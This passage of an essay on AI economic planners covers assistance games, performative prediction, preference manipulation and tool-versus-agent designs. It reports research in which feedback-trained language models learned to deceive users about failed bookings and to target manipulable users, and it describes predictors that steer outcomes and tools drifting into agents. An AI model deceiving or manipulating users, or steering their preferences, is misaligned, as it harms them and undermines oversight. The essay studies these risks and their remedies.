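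Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to defer to people. Suppose a plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 10. Carrying it out gains 2 points on average. If people know which case they are in and can veto the plan, the average gain rises to 6. Deferring is still better if people misjudge the case less than 40 percent of the time.

People who have never tried Y would judge it wrongly about half the time, so a planner would gain nothing by deferring to them about it. In an assistance game, a machine can learn what people want, but the original version assumes that people already know this themselves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for also allowing incomplete preferences, where a person has no settled ranking of some options. Incomplete preferences fit new goods better,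 but a planner would still need to let people try them.

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the computer game Minecraft without being told which house they wanted. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant cut the number of actions a simulated person took from 200 to 158, and more of the house got built. It also learned from corrections. When a person removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks. Real players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

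A standard learning method did much worse on the same task. Early in training, its guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing, much like the cautious controller that never acts. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave, which would be harder to get for a whole population than for one person building a house.

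Asking people questions also burdens them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that predicts the likely answers to a question and asks it only if they would improve its next action enough to outweigh the burden of asking. In tests with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of their preferences about household tasks. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the assistant often calculated that it could act without asking first. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, so more reasoning doesn't automatically lead a model to consult people.

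A machine that watches people without communicating with them can be impossible to correct in the short term. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible next move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two sensible moves for the other shape. If the robot starts out giving the right shape a 30 percent chance, seeing that move raises the chance to only 46 percent, so the robot builds the wrong shape. The person's other move would make the wrong shape seem even more likely. A robot that treats the person's moves as deliberate signals avoids this mistake. A planner that only observes purchases might also keep a mistaken belief if the purchases are consistent with it.

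One objection to using assistance games for planning is that the machine in them is an agent by design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as one of two players, and it chooses its actions for their effects on the person's reward. An assistance game therefore shows how an agent could have a reason to accept correction, not how a planner could remain a tool. Even that reason may not last. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might pass the objective to the machine, which would then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also left to later work the case of many people with competing aims, which every economic planner faces.

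### Learning without new experiments

A planner can learn a lot from variation that it didn't cause. If a landslide cuts off fuel for half a district's stoves, the planner can see which households switch to electric heaters and which do without. But such accidents don't help with a good that nobody has supplied. Differences between places can also mislead. If the planner sends more heaters to colder villages, it may find more illness where there are more heaters, because of the cold. A planner that gets better at preventing shortages will also have fewer of them to learn from.

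Pilots chosen and run by people are the closest substitute for probing by a machine. Suppose officials supply Y to a tenth of the towns in the first period and X to the rest. If this shows what Y is worth as clearly as a national trial would, the average total rises from 77 to 77.9, and only a tenth of the population bears the risk. But pilots can't show everything. A telephone network in one town is little use for calling people elsewhere, and a trial of cars in one town won't show what happens to steel supplies when every town wants cars. People may also use a good differently if they know officials will take it back in six months.

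Simulation harms nobody and can help a planner choose between experiments, much as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant simulates possible answers before deciding whether to ask a question. But a household's simulated preferences about Y come entirely from the model's data and assumptions. Digital twins like those Peng and colleagues tested would be a weak basis for skipping a trial of a new good.

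Another country may already have tried Y. If people in a neighbouring country have used it for ten years and mostly like it, the planner might raise its estimate of the chance that Y is good to 90 percent. The average worth of Y is then 9, so even a planner that acts on averages would supply it. Differences in climate, income or habits could still make the neighbour's experience a poor guide. And if every country waited for another to try Y first, none would learn whether it is good.

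### How much agency does exploring take?

A planner doesn't need long-range plans to explore. In the ten-period example, suppose it flips a coin each period to decide whether to supply X or Y until it has tried Y, then supplies whichever good is worth more. This is a simple case of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. The planner averages about 75 points, gaining 15 of the 17 points that probing can add, without considering later periods or weighing the cost of a trial against its benefits. It does adapt to what it finds, which is a modest degree of agency, but it has no reason to resist being switched off or to acquire more resources.

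A better reason to worry is that a planner values information more when it looks further ahead. With 1,000 periods instead of ten, trying Y would be worthwhile even if it had only a 0.15 percent chance of being good. Such a planner could justify a long series of trials that make people alive today worse off to benefit people much later, even though each trial would almost certainly be useless. Officials could guard against this by limiting how far ahead the planner counts benefits or how much any household can lose in a trial.

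Simple rules for experimenting need limits too. A rule that gives people either a safe medicine or an untested one by coin flip could kill some of them even though it involves no agency, so somebody has to decide which goods the planner may try, and on whom.

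## When does a planner start to influence what people want?

A household that tries Y for a year may grow fond of it, buy things that go with it and forget how it managed before. A trial that officials meant only as a measurement may then have helped to create the want it measured. This can happen under any plan, and it doesn't yet show that the planner is steering anybody. Three situations are easy to confuse:

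- A plan changes people. A new bus line to the coast gives a town a taste for swimming, but nothing in the planner's score depends on that.
- The score would rise if people changed. A planner that earns its score from reported satisfaction would do better if people wanted whatever is easiest to supply, even if its optimizer never discovers this.
- The optimizer discovers such a change and picks plans that bring it about.

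*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines useful terms for the last two situations. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. The argument from knowledge moves quickly from the first situation to the third, but each step between them can fail.

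### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this effect *performativity*. Some forecasts help make themselves come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will die, which leads doctors to withdraw treatment that might have saved the patient. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital and the staff arrange extra care that keeps the patient out.

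Suppose a planner forecasts that a share $q$ of people will choose a bicycle over a stove, and stocks and advertises the two goods accordingly. People partly follow what they see in the shops, so the share that actually chooses a bicycle is $0.2 + 0.6q$. If the planner forecasts 90 percent, 74 percent choose one. If it then forecasts 74 percent, about 64 percent do. If it keeps using each result as its next forecast, the share approaches 50 percent, where the forecast matches the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

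But the forecast that comes true does not have the smallest error. If a bicycle counts as 1 and a stove as 0, the error is the average squared difference between $q$ and each person's choice. Forecasting 50 percent gives an error of 0.25. Forecasting 100 percent gives 0.20, because 80 percent of people then choose a bicycle, which makes their choices easier to predict.

Performative prediction makes this general. Let $\theta$ stand for a model, $\ell(\theta; z)$ for its error on a person's data $z$, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from putting the model to use. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

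$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. In the example, 50 percent is stable, while 100 percent and, by symmetry, 0 percent are optimal. A planner that only refits its model to the latest records settles on the stable forecast, and it can't tell from those records that a lower error was available. Refitting always settles on a stable model if the model affects the data weakly enough and the error function is well behaved.

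So a planner can forecast well in two ways. *Learning* means fitting the data as they are, and *steering* means shifting people's choices until the data are easier to fit. A planner that only learns still influences people, since each forecast in the example shifts what they choose, but it doesn't select its forecasts for that effect.

### Ninety right out of a hundred

Suppose a planner tries to stock the right good for each of 100 people before they order. Half will choose a bicycle and half a stove, but the planner can't tell who will choose which, so it gets 50 right on average. It then puts bicycles in every shop window and makes stoves hard to find. Now 90 people choose a bicycle, and the planner gets 90 right by forecasting a bicycle for everybody.

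The planner's accuracy improves even if nobody is better off. If the publicity changed people's tastes, the 40 who switched may enjoy a bicycle just as much as they would have enjoyed a stove. If they switched only because stoves were scarce, they have lost something. If the planner's target were only to stock the shops, it would gain nothing from this kind of steering, because it would need only the totals, which it already knew.

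Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could go in this direction. Let $z(u)$ be person $u$'s data now, and $z_f(u)$ what they would be if the firm took action $f$. The firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause with any of its available actions:

$$P = \sup_{f} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

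If a changed choice counts as a distance of 1, the planner above has a power of at least 0.4, because at least 40 of the 100 people must have switched.

Their main result compares a model $\theta_{SL}$ that a firm fits to existing data with the performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$:

$$PR(\theta_{SL}) \le PR(\theta_{PO}) + 4LP,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the error can change as a person's data change. If no action moves people much, then the data after any action look like today's data, and a model that fits today's data will be nearly the best one afterwards. With $L = 1$ and a power of 0.001, steering could improve the share of correct forecasts by at most 0.4 percentage points. With a power of 0.4 the formula allows an improvement of 160 percentage points, which is impossible, so it no longer limits anything. High power makes steering possible without guaranteeing that it pays.

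Unlike a small firm, a sole planner has no rival that people can turn to. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues assume that people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision only if the trouble is less than the extra value they get from the service compared with the next best option. If a service is worth 10 points to people and a rival's is worth 8, a firm can make them go to at most 2 points of trouble. Without a rival, the limit is 10. A household that can get heat only through the plan might move house, fill in many forms or accept a stove it dislikes, as long as the total trouble doesn't exceed the full value of being warm.

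In the same model, competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can reduce each firm's power to zero. Firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly, and a firm that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power. A planner with no competitors and data on every household would therefore have every advantage the model considers. It would have much less power over goods that people can make for themselves or do without.

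### Following the arrows

A planner's power determines how far it could influence people, but its objective determines whether doing so raises its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with a causal influence diagram, which has arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A *control incentive* on a variable is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the objective. If such a path exists, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive.

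If a planner is scored on reported satisfaction, its plan can affect the score through the goods people receive and through what they will want by the end of the year. The designers intended the planner to raise the score through goods, but the effect on later wants also gives it an incentive to change what people want.

If the score instead depends on wants that a survey recorded before the plan, the control incentive on later wants disappears. The recorded wants and the goods both have arrows to the score. The plan still has an arrow to later wants, but no arrow leads from later wants to the score.

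Suppose a planner must send each of 100 households either a bicycle or a stove. An anonymous survey has found that half want each, so the planner doesn't know which households want which. A household gets 3 points from the good it wants and 2 from the other, so sending everyone a bicycle yields 250 points. If a campaign first gets 90 households to want bicycles, reported satisfaction rises to 290. But the plan is still worth 250 when scored by the wants recorded in the survey, so by that measure the campaign gains nothing and any resources spent on it are wasted.

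The test shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and it depends on someone drawing the arrows correctly. It also doesn't cover side effects, so a plan could change wants a great deal without any control incentive on them. The recorded wants must also stay independent of the plan, so a model fitted to people's responses to earlier plans can't safely replace them, as with the recommender that learned from past clicks.

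The planner's time horizon also matters. A planner that surveys people every January and optimizes one year at a time can't raise that year's score by changing what people want, because the survey is already done. If it optimizes over ten years, it can, because this year's plan affects next January's survey, which affects next year's score. Surveying people before each annual plan doesn't prevent this.

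### Training can expose a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning systems pursue incentives that their designers meant to keep hidden. In one test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds one point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. The researchers trained the program to count only the current round, so it should have defected. If it cooperated, it was giving up points now to improve its own future conditions, much as a planner might invest in making people easier to satisfy.

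Programs with ordinary training almost always defected. Population-based training runs many copies of a program at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, many programs cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward was the same as before, but a copy that was cooperating now had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tended to score well and be copied.

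Other set-ups also failed. A different outer learning process exposed the incentive when it added up rewards over more than one round. Even without any outer process, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs, and the programs cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. Q-learning's tendency to repeat the same action made cooperation look better than it was.

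A second test used a plain prediction task in which a deliberately bad forecast of one number made another number easier to predict later. Again, models trained in the ordinary way passed, while those trained with population-based training often failed.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, this extra change appeared only above about 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

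The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the copies between separate environments, so that when a copy invests in one environment, the next copy there gets the benefits. Swapping brought undesirable behaviour close to the normal level in both small tests, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It didn't work well in the news recommender.

These are toy environments, and Krueger and colleagues built the incentives into them on purpose, but the results still show that checking the objective is not enough. A ministry might run twenty regional planners, each of which optimizes only the current month. If it replaces the four lowest-scoring planners every year with copies of the four highest-scoring, it will favour planners whose earlier plans happened to make people easier to satisfy. This can happen even if no planner looks ahead and no official intends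 it.

### Which wants should count?

Recording wants in advance assumes that the old wants are the right ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, how a person scores an AI's actions depends on their state of mind, and those actions can change that state.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first showing and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later showing 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them should therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and no way back after the change. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best without it, such an AI has an incentive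 to cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Similarly, if the bicycle campaign subtracts 100 points in its first year and then adds 40 a year, a planner with a three-year horizon won't run it, but one with a four-year horizon will.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Whose wants count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | Rewards creating wants that are easy to satisfy |
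| Their wants at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Their wants at the start | Can lock people into wants they would have outgrown |
| Their wants as they would have developed without the AI | Rules out help in improving on that development |
| Their wants at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit little except inaction |
| Their wants at the present step only | Misses harm that appears later |
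| One set of wants that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of wants they could come to have, each of which must favour the AI over its absence | May permit only inaction |

Shortening the planning horizon helps prevent the conversion of Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately and damages their trust later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it than a far-sighted one. Likewise, a planner that looked only one month ahead might promote a gadget that people regret buying a few months later.

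Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples and assume that the AI knows how people's wants change. The result is more worrying in one respect because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They also point out that people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. A planner needs only an adequate objective, not a correct theory of changing wants, but the people who judge whether the objective is adequate may be people whose wants the planner has changed.

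### Tests with language models and real users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models started out well behaved. In one setting, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or theft in users who would respond warmly.

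When only 2 percent of the users in the therapy setting were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An official who checked a random sample of fifty conversations would find about one such user. Mixing in safety training reduced the harm only a little, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using other language models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

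This is the third situation from the start of the section, since the models learned in training to act on the incentive. But the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The closest parallel for a planner is a system that talks to every household and learns from how satisfied people say they are. It could raise its score by supplying better stoves, or by finding people who are easy to persuade and convincing them that their stoves are fine.

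Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, ran a large field experiment in which a short-video platform reminded people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. The recommendation algorithm learned from the changed behaviour and adjusted what it showed people. The effects lasted for weeks after the reminders stopped.

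The experiment shows that a brief intervention can have lasting effects when a system learns from people's reactions, and that those effects can be the opposite of what the designers wanted. It doesn't show that the algorithm was trying to keep anyone awake. Similarly, if a planner ran a six-month trial, people's reactions might still shape its plans long after officials had declared the trial over.

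### People who see the plan coming

Economists have met a related problem. Suppose a planner finds in its records that cutting the price of coats in January raises sales by 40 percent, so it cuts the price every January. People learn to wait, December sales collapse, and the planner can no longer use the 40 percent figure to predict sales. In what became known as the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic models fitted to past behaviour generally have this weakness, because the way people make decisions depends on the policy they expect.

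*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) considers the obvious response, refitting the model after every change of policy. In most of the paper's examples, this process settled on a policy that was worse than the best available. In some, it never settled, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

They then showed that a planner can do badly even with a perfect model and an objective everybody agrees on. One of their examples is a flood plain, and we can add some numbers to it. Suppose a hundred households could each gain 2 points by building there, but without dams each would lose 5 points to floods. Dams for the whole area would cost the planner 300 points. The best outcome is that nobody builds, so the planner announces that there will be no dams.

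But once the houses are there, dams would take 300 points off the total and floods would take off 500, so a planner that picks the best plan from that point on will build the dams. The households foresee this and build the houses. They gain 200 points, the dams take off 300, and the total is −100 instead of 0. The original plan was the best one, but it failed because everybody knew the planner would later have a reason to abandon it.

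In the two-period version, people choose $x_1$ and then $x_2$, the planner sets policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $S$ is the objective. A planner that waits until the second period to choose $\pi_2$ leaves out the term

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The first factor is how much people's earlier choices depend on the policy they expect later, and the bracketed term is the value of those choices. By the second period the earlier choices have been made, so the planner treats them as fixed. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, and Kydland and Prescott's work on it contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on conflicts between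 people.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory can't be applied to economic planning when people form rational expectations. Their objection applies to an optimizer that officials rerun every month with fresh figures, and people could anticipate a public, predictable program more easily than a minister. The conclusion seems too strong for goods like bread, where households have little to gain by outguessing the planner. But the objection is serious for investment, housing and factories. Soviet factory managers learned to anticipate that beating a target would raise the next one.

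The economists' advice is also in tension with the advice from alignment research. Kydland and Prescott want policy makers to consider how their policies affect behaviour and to commit to rules that improve it, such as a ban on building in flood plains. Everitt and colleagues want to remove an AI's incentive to influence what people want. The two are compatible if the planner can consider its effects on people's expectations while ignoring its effects on their tastes, but the same announcement will often change both.

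### Three remedies

The three main technical remedies all try to weaken the link between the score and people's changing wants. The simplest is to freeze past preferences. Its main drawback is lock-in, since a planner that still used a survey from before television would never find any demand for television. It can also leave people miserable. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

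Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more flexible version. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's wants are a good example. Let $U(a, Z_a)$ be the ordinary score of a plan $a$, where $Z_a$ are the wants that result from it. A *path-specific objective* scores the plan as

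$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ are the wants that would have developed under some default plan $\bar a$. The bicycle campaign has an ordinary score of 290 and a path-specific score of 250. Freezing is the special case in which wants stay as they are now.

In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a man is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, though it takes the short path if the man falls in by accident. Similarly, a planner with this kind of objective would not campaign to make people want standard stoves, but it would supply more of them if people came to want them for other reasons.

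Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the news recommender simulation. It slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Context swapping reduced the change at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommender more accurate. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if wants are *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Beyond a single step, experiments also can't measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so the planner would need a trustworthy simulation of how wants would develop under the default plan.

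The third remedy is to penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on users' past choices to forecast how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then penalised recommenders for causing changes that differed from "safe" ones, such as those that would occur if users saw items at random. In simulation, the penalised recommender avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. Carroll and colleagues admit that no list of safe changes will be complete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless changes, and perhaps on good ones like learning to cook.

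The last two remedies both need a baseline, which is harder to find for an economy than for a recommender. A company can imagine showing videos at random or switching the feed off, but nobody can run an economy at random or suspend it for a year to see what people would want without it. The baseline would have to be a market or another plan, such as last year's, and each of these shapes what people want in its own way. Choosing the baseline would be a political decision with a large effect on the score.

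### Don't markets do this too?

Defenders of planning can fairly reply that outside influences already shape everyone's wants. Firms advertise, schools teach, politicians campaign, and children grow up liking the food their parents could afford. Carroll and colleagues also list marketing, therapy and education among the fields that openly try to influence people. A planner with a frozen or path-specific objective would in one respect influence wants less than a market does, since many firms in a market pay people to create demand.

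Fybish and Susnjak describe a related dispute, drawn from Khosrowi, about forecasting models. One side welcomes a model's influence if the results are good, and the other wants to counteract it. Khosrowi finds both positions unsatisfactory, because the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may lose real benefits. A planner that had to counteract all its influence on what people want could not teach them to read, since reading might make them want books.

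The objection is right that influence alone can't count against planning, but it doesn't show that all influence is equally worrying. A stove maker that advertises heavily still loses customers if its stoves are bad, and other firms advertise against it. A sole planner faces less resistance, and it can change supply, prices and publicity together. If it also writes the survey people use to judge it, a successful publicity campaign will look like a well-chosen plan.

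The last rule in Carroll and colleagues' table offers a partial way to tell the difference. It allows influence only if people would prefer the result both by their old wants and by any new ones they could come to have. Teaching people to read would probably pass. If the bicycle campaign cost nothing, it would pass when the planner applies the rule to the total, which stays at 250 by the old wants and rises to 290 by the new ones. It fails when the planner applies the rule to each household, because the fifty households that wanted a stove had an even chance of getting one when the planner shared out bicycles and stoves equally at random, and they have no chance after the campaign.

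## Can the asking and acting be kept outside the optimizer?

An optimizer can influence people only through the questions, trials and plans that reach them. One precaution is to have people, or simple code that anyone can read, ask the questions, run the trials and issue the plans, while the optimizer only calculates. AI researchers have argued since the early 2010s over whether this arrangement would work and whether it would last.

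### Tools, agents and services

The best-known argument for keeping the asking and acting outside the optimizer is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Most software keeps calculating and acting separate, so programmers can leave the acting out.

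He also answered the objection that a tool would have to collect data itself. The tool can take its data as fixed and, if more would help, report what it would collect and why. People could later let it skip review of particular steps, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that people will turn such tools into agents because agents perform better. Drivers, for example, want directions only so that they can reach their destination. Requiring a person to approve each decision also slows decisions down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to decide, making the software infinitely fast only doubles the firm's speed. Gwern adds that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect, and that an agent can always match a tool by learning not to act where acting doesn't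 help.

The point about learning is weaker for a planner than it looks, because many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on. An optimizer can do that without acting on the economy. Being able to act does help with experiments on the outside world, since a trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the usual number of participants. But software can recommend when to stop a trial and leave the stopping to officials.

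*Tools want to become agents* raises the subtler problem that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider all its owners' resources, including itself. An optimizer asked for the cheapest way to keep shops stocked might recommend that officials let it send orders straight to the warehouses. The officials could refuse, but the recommendation might well be correct.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected advanced AI to develop as a large collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, rather than as a single mind with a goal. Agents would be just one kind of service. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of Google Translate, which would still only translate even if it were vastly better. Much of a planner's work could be divided this way. One service could forecast demand for heating and another could schedule trains, and neither would need a goal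 for the whole economy. But steel that goes into trains can't go into stoves, so something has to reconcile the services' demands, and that requires an objective for the whole economy. Dividing up the work therefore confines the problem to a smaller part of the planner but doesn't solve it.

### A machine that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a design called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If asked whether 5,000 crates of stoves will be enough for the mountain villages this winter, it might give a probability of 0.8.

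The proposal breaks agency down into three elements, each a matter of degree:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- *Affordances* are the things a system is able to do in the world.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another. A program that classifies photographs purely by the evidence has none, but it acquires a slight preference if its designers make one label count twice as much.

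The researchers claim that people could lose control of a system only if it has intelligence, affordances (ways to act) and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and tries to eliminate goals. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

An economic optimizer has an objective, so it can't be a Scientist AI. But it could use a separate Scientist AI to forecast each plan's results, and then score those forecasts itself.

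The researchers describe several ways agency could return. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed in the results, which is nearly how monthly planning works. A system rewarded for long-run accuracy might score better by making the world more predictable. Questions with impossible premises are also risky, because any probability is then a valid answer, and a system with a hidden goal could choose the one that serves it. "What happens if we guarantee 100 A and 20 B?" is such a question in an economy that lacks the labour to make both. The proposed safeguards include rejecting such questions, asking for forecasts as if nobody would ever see them, and having a second copy of the system check whether releasing an answer could do harm.

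The design also covers experiments. Software estimates how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and people decide which ones to run. If the software estimates a 50 percent chance that a new heater is worth making, a pilot that settled the question would yield one bit of information, while a questionnaire that gets the answer right 60 percent of the time would yield only about 0.03 bits. But a pilot that settled an equally uncertain, unimportant question would also yield one bit. Ranking pilots by how much they would improve the plan requires the objective, so the ranking should be done outside the part that has no goals.

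### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more formal version of the question-answering part in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor honest, even if it is wrong, when its answers approximate the probabilities that follow from its data and initial assumptions, whatever effects the answers may have.

Part of the method is to record each piece of data either as something somebody measured or proved, or as something somebody said. The Soviet farms' false report would be recorded as "the district reported 2,000 tons of potatoes", and whether the potatoes existed would have a separate probability. This would be very useful to a planner, although the planner would still need other evidence to detect the lie. Bengio and colleagues state what the software that sorts data into these two kinds must achieve, but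 they haven't built it.

The other part is called *consequence-invariant* training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards or selects it for the effects of its answers. The results of a plan may enter the data for a later round of training, but only as ordinary records. This rules out selecting predictors by how well their regions do, or even by the accuracy of their published forecasts, because either could favour predictors that influence people.

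An example adapted from theirs shows why accuracy is not enough. Suppose the number of people who cycle to work rises or falls by one step each month. People follow the forecast, so if the predictor gives a rise a probability $q$ between 1/4 and 3/4, a rise happens with probability $q$. Every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor that prefers a level 10 steps above today's could forecast 3/4 whenever cycling is below that level and 1/4 whenever it is above. It would bring cycling to that level without ever making a wrong forecast.

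Consequence-invariance is a symmetry condition that rules this out. If researchers relabel future outcomes in a way that changes neither the past nor the initial probabilities, the answers should stay the same apart from the labels. Here the relabelling swaps rises and falls. Write the forecast at level $z$ as $1/2 + b(z)$, with today's level as 0. The condition is then

$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

The steering predictor pushes upward at both −5 and +5, so it violates the condition. But a predictor that always pulled cycling back to today's level would satisfy the condition, so the protection is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to meet the condition exactly, because training leaves errors, so they require only that the training process treats relabelled versions alike.

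Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even after a safety check has screened them. Group all possible predictors by how well they do in training. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

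$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that $R$ and $C$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 percent chance and all were independent, the probability would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that real errors may not be independent, and that nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly in practice.

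This reasoning is more reassuring about scheming than about mistakes. In the economy of lamps and batteries, a single bad weight led to a worthless plan. The predictor could have shown that lamps are useless without batteries, but only if somebody had asked. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agentic systems that use the predictor.

### Who does what in a planner

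Bengio and colleagues call the code around the predictor a *scaffold*. It may look things up, run programs and decide which answers to release, as long as it follows explicit rules that people can audit. Each lookup must improve the answer to the current question, and the predictor may use the results only as evidence. The predictor must not learn to steer the world through its requests. If a learned component chooses what to look up, its designers should reward it for better predictions, not for effects on the world.

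A search of warehouse records fits these rules easily. A pilot fits them badly, because it changes how some people spend their winter, so somebody outside the software should authorize it. A planner along these lines could divide its work as follows:

| Step | Who decides | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | The statistics office | Which answers would reduce its uncertainty most |
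| Authorizing a pilot | An elected council | Forecasts of the results and risks |
| Setting the objective | Parliament | What each draft formula would lead to |
| Computing the plan | Nobody, once the formula is fixed | The best-scoring plan and some close alternatives |
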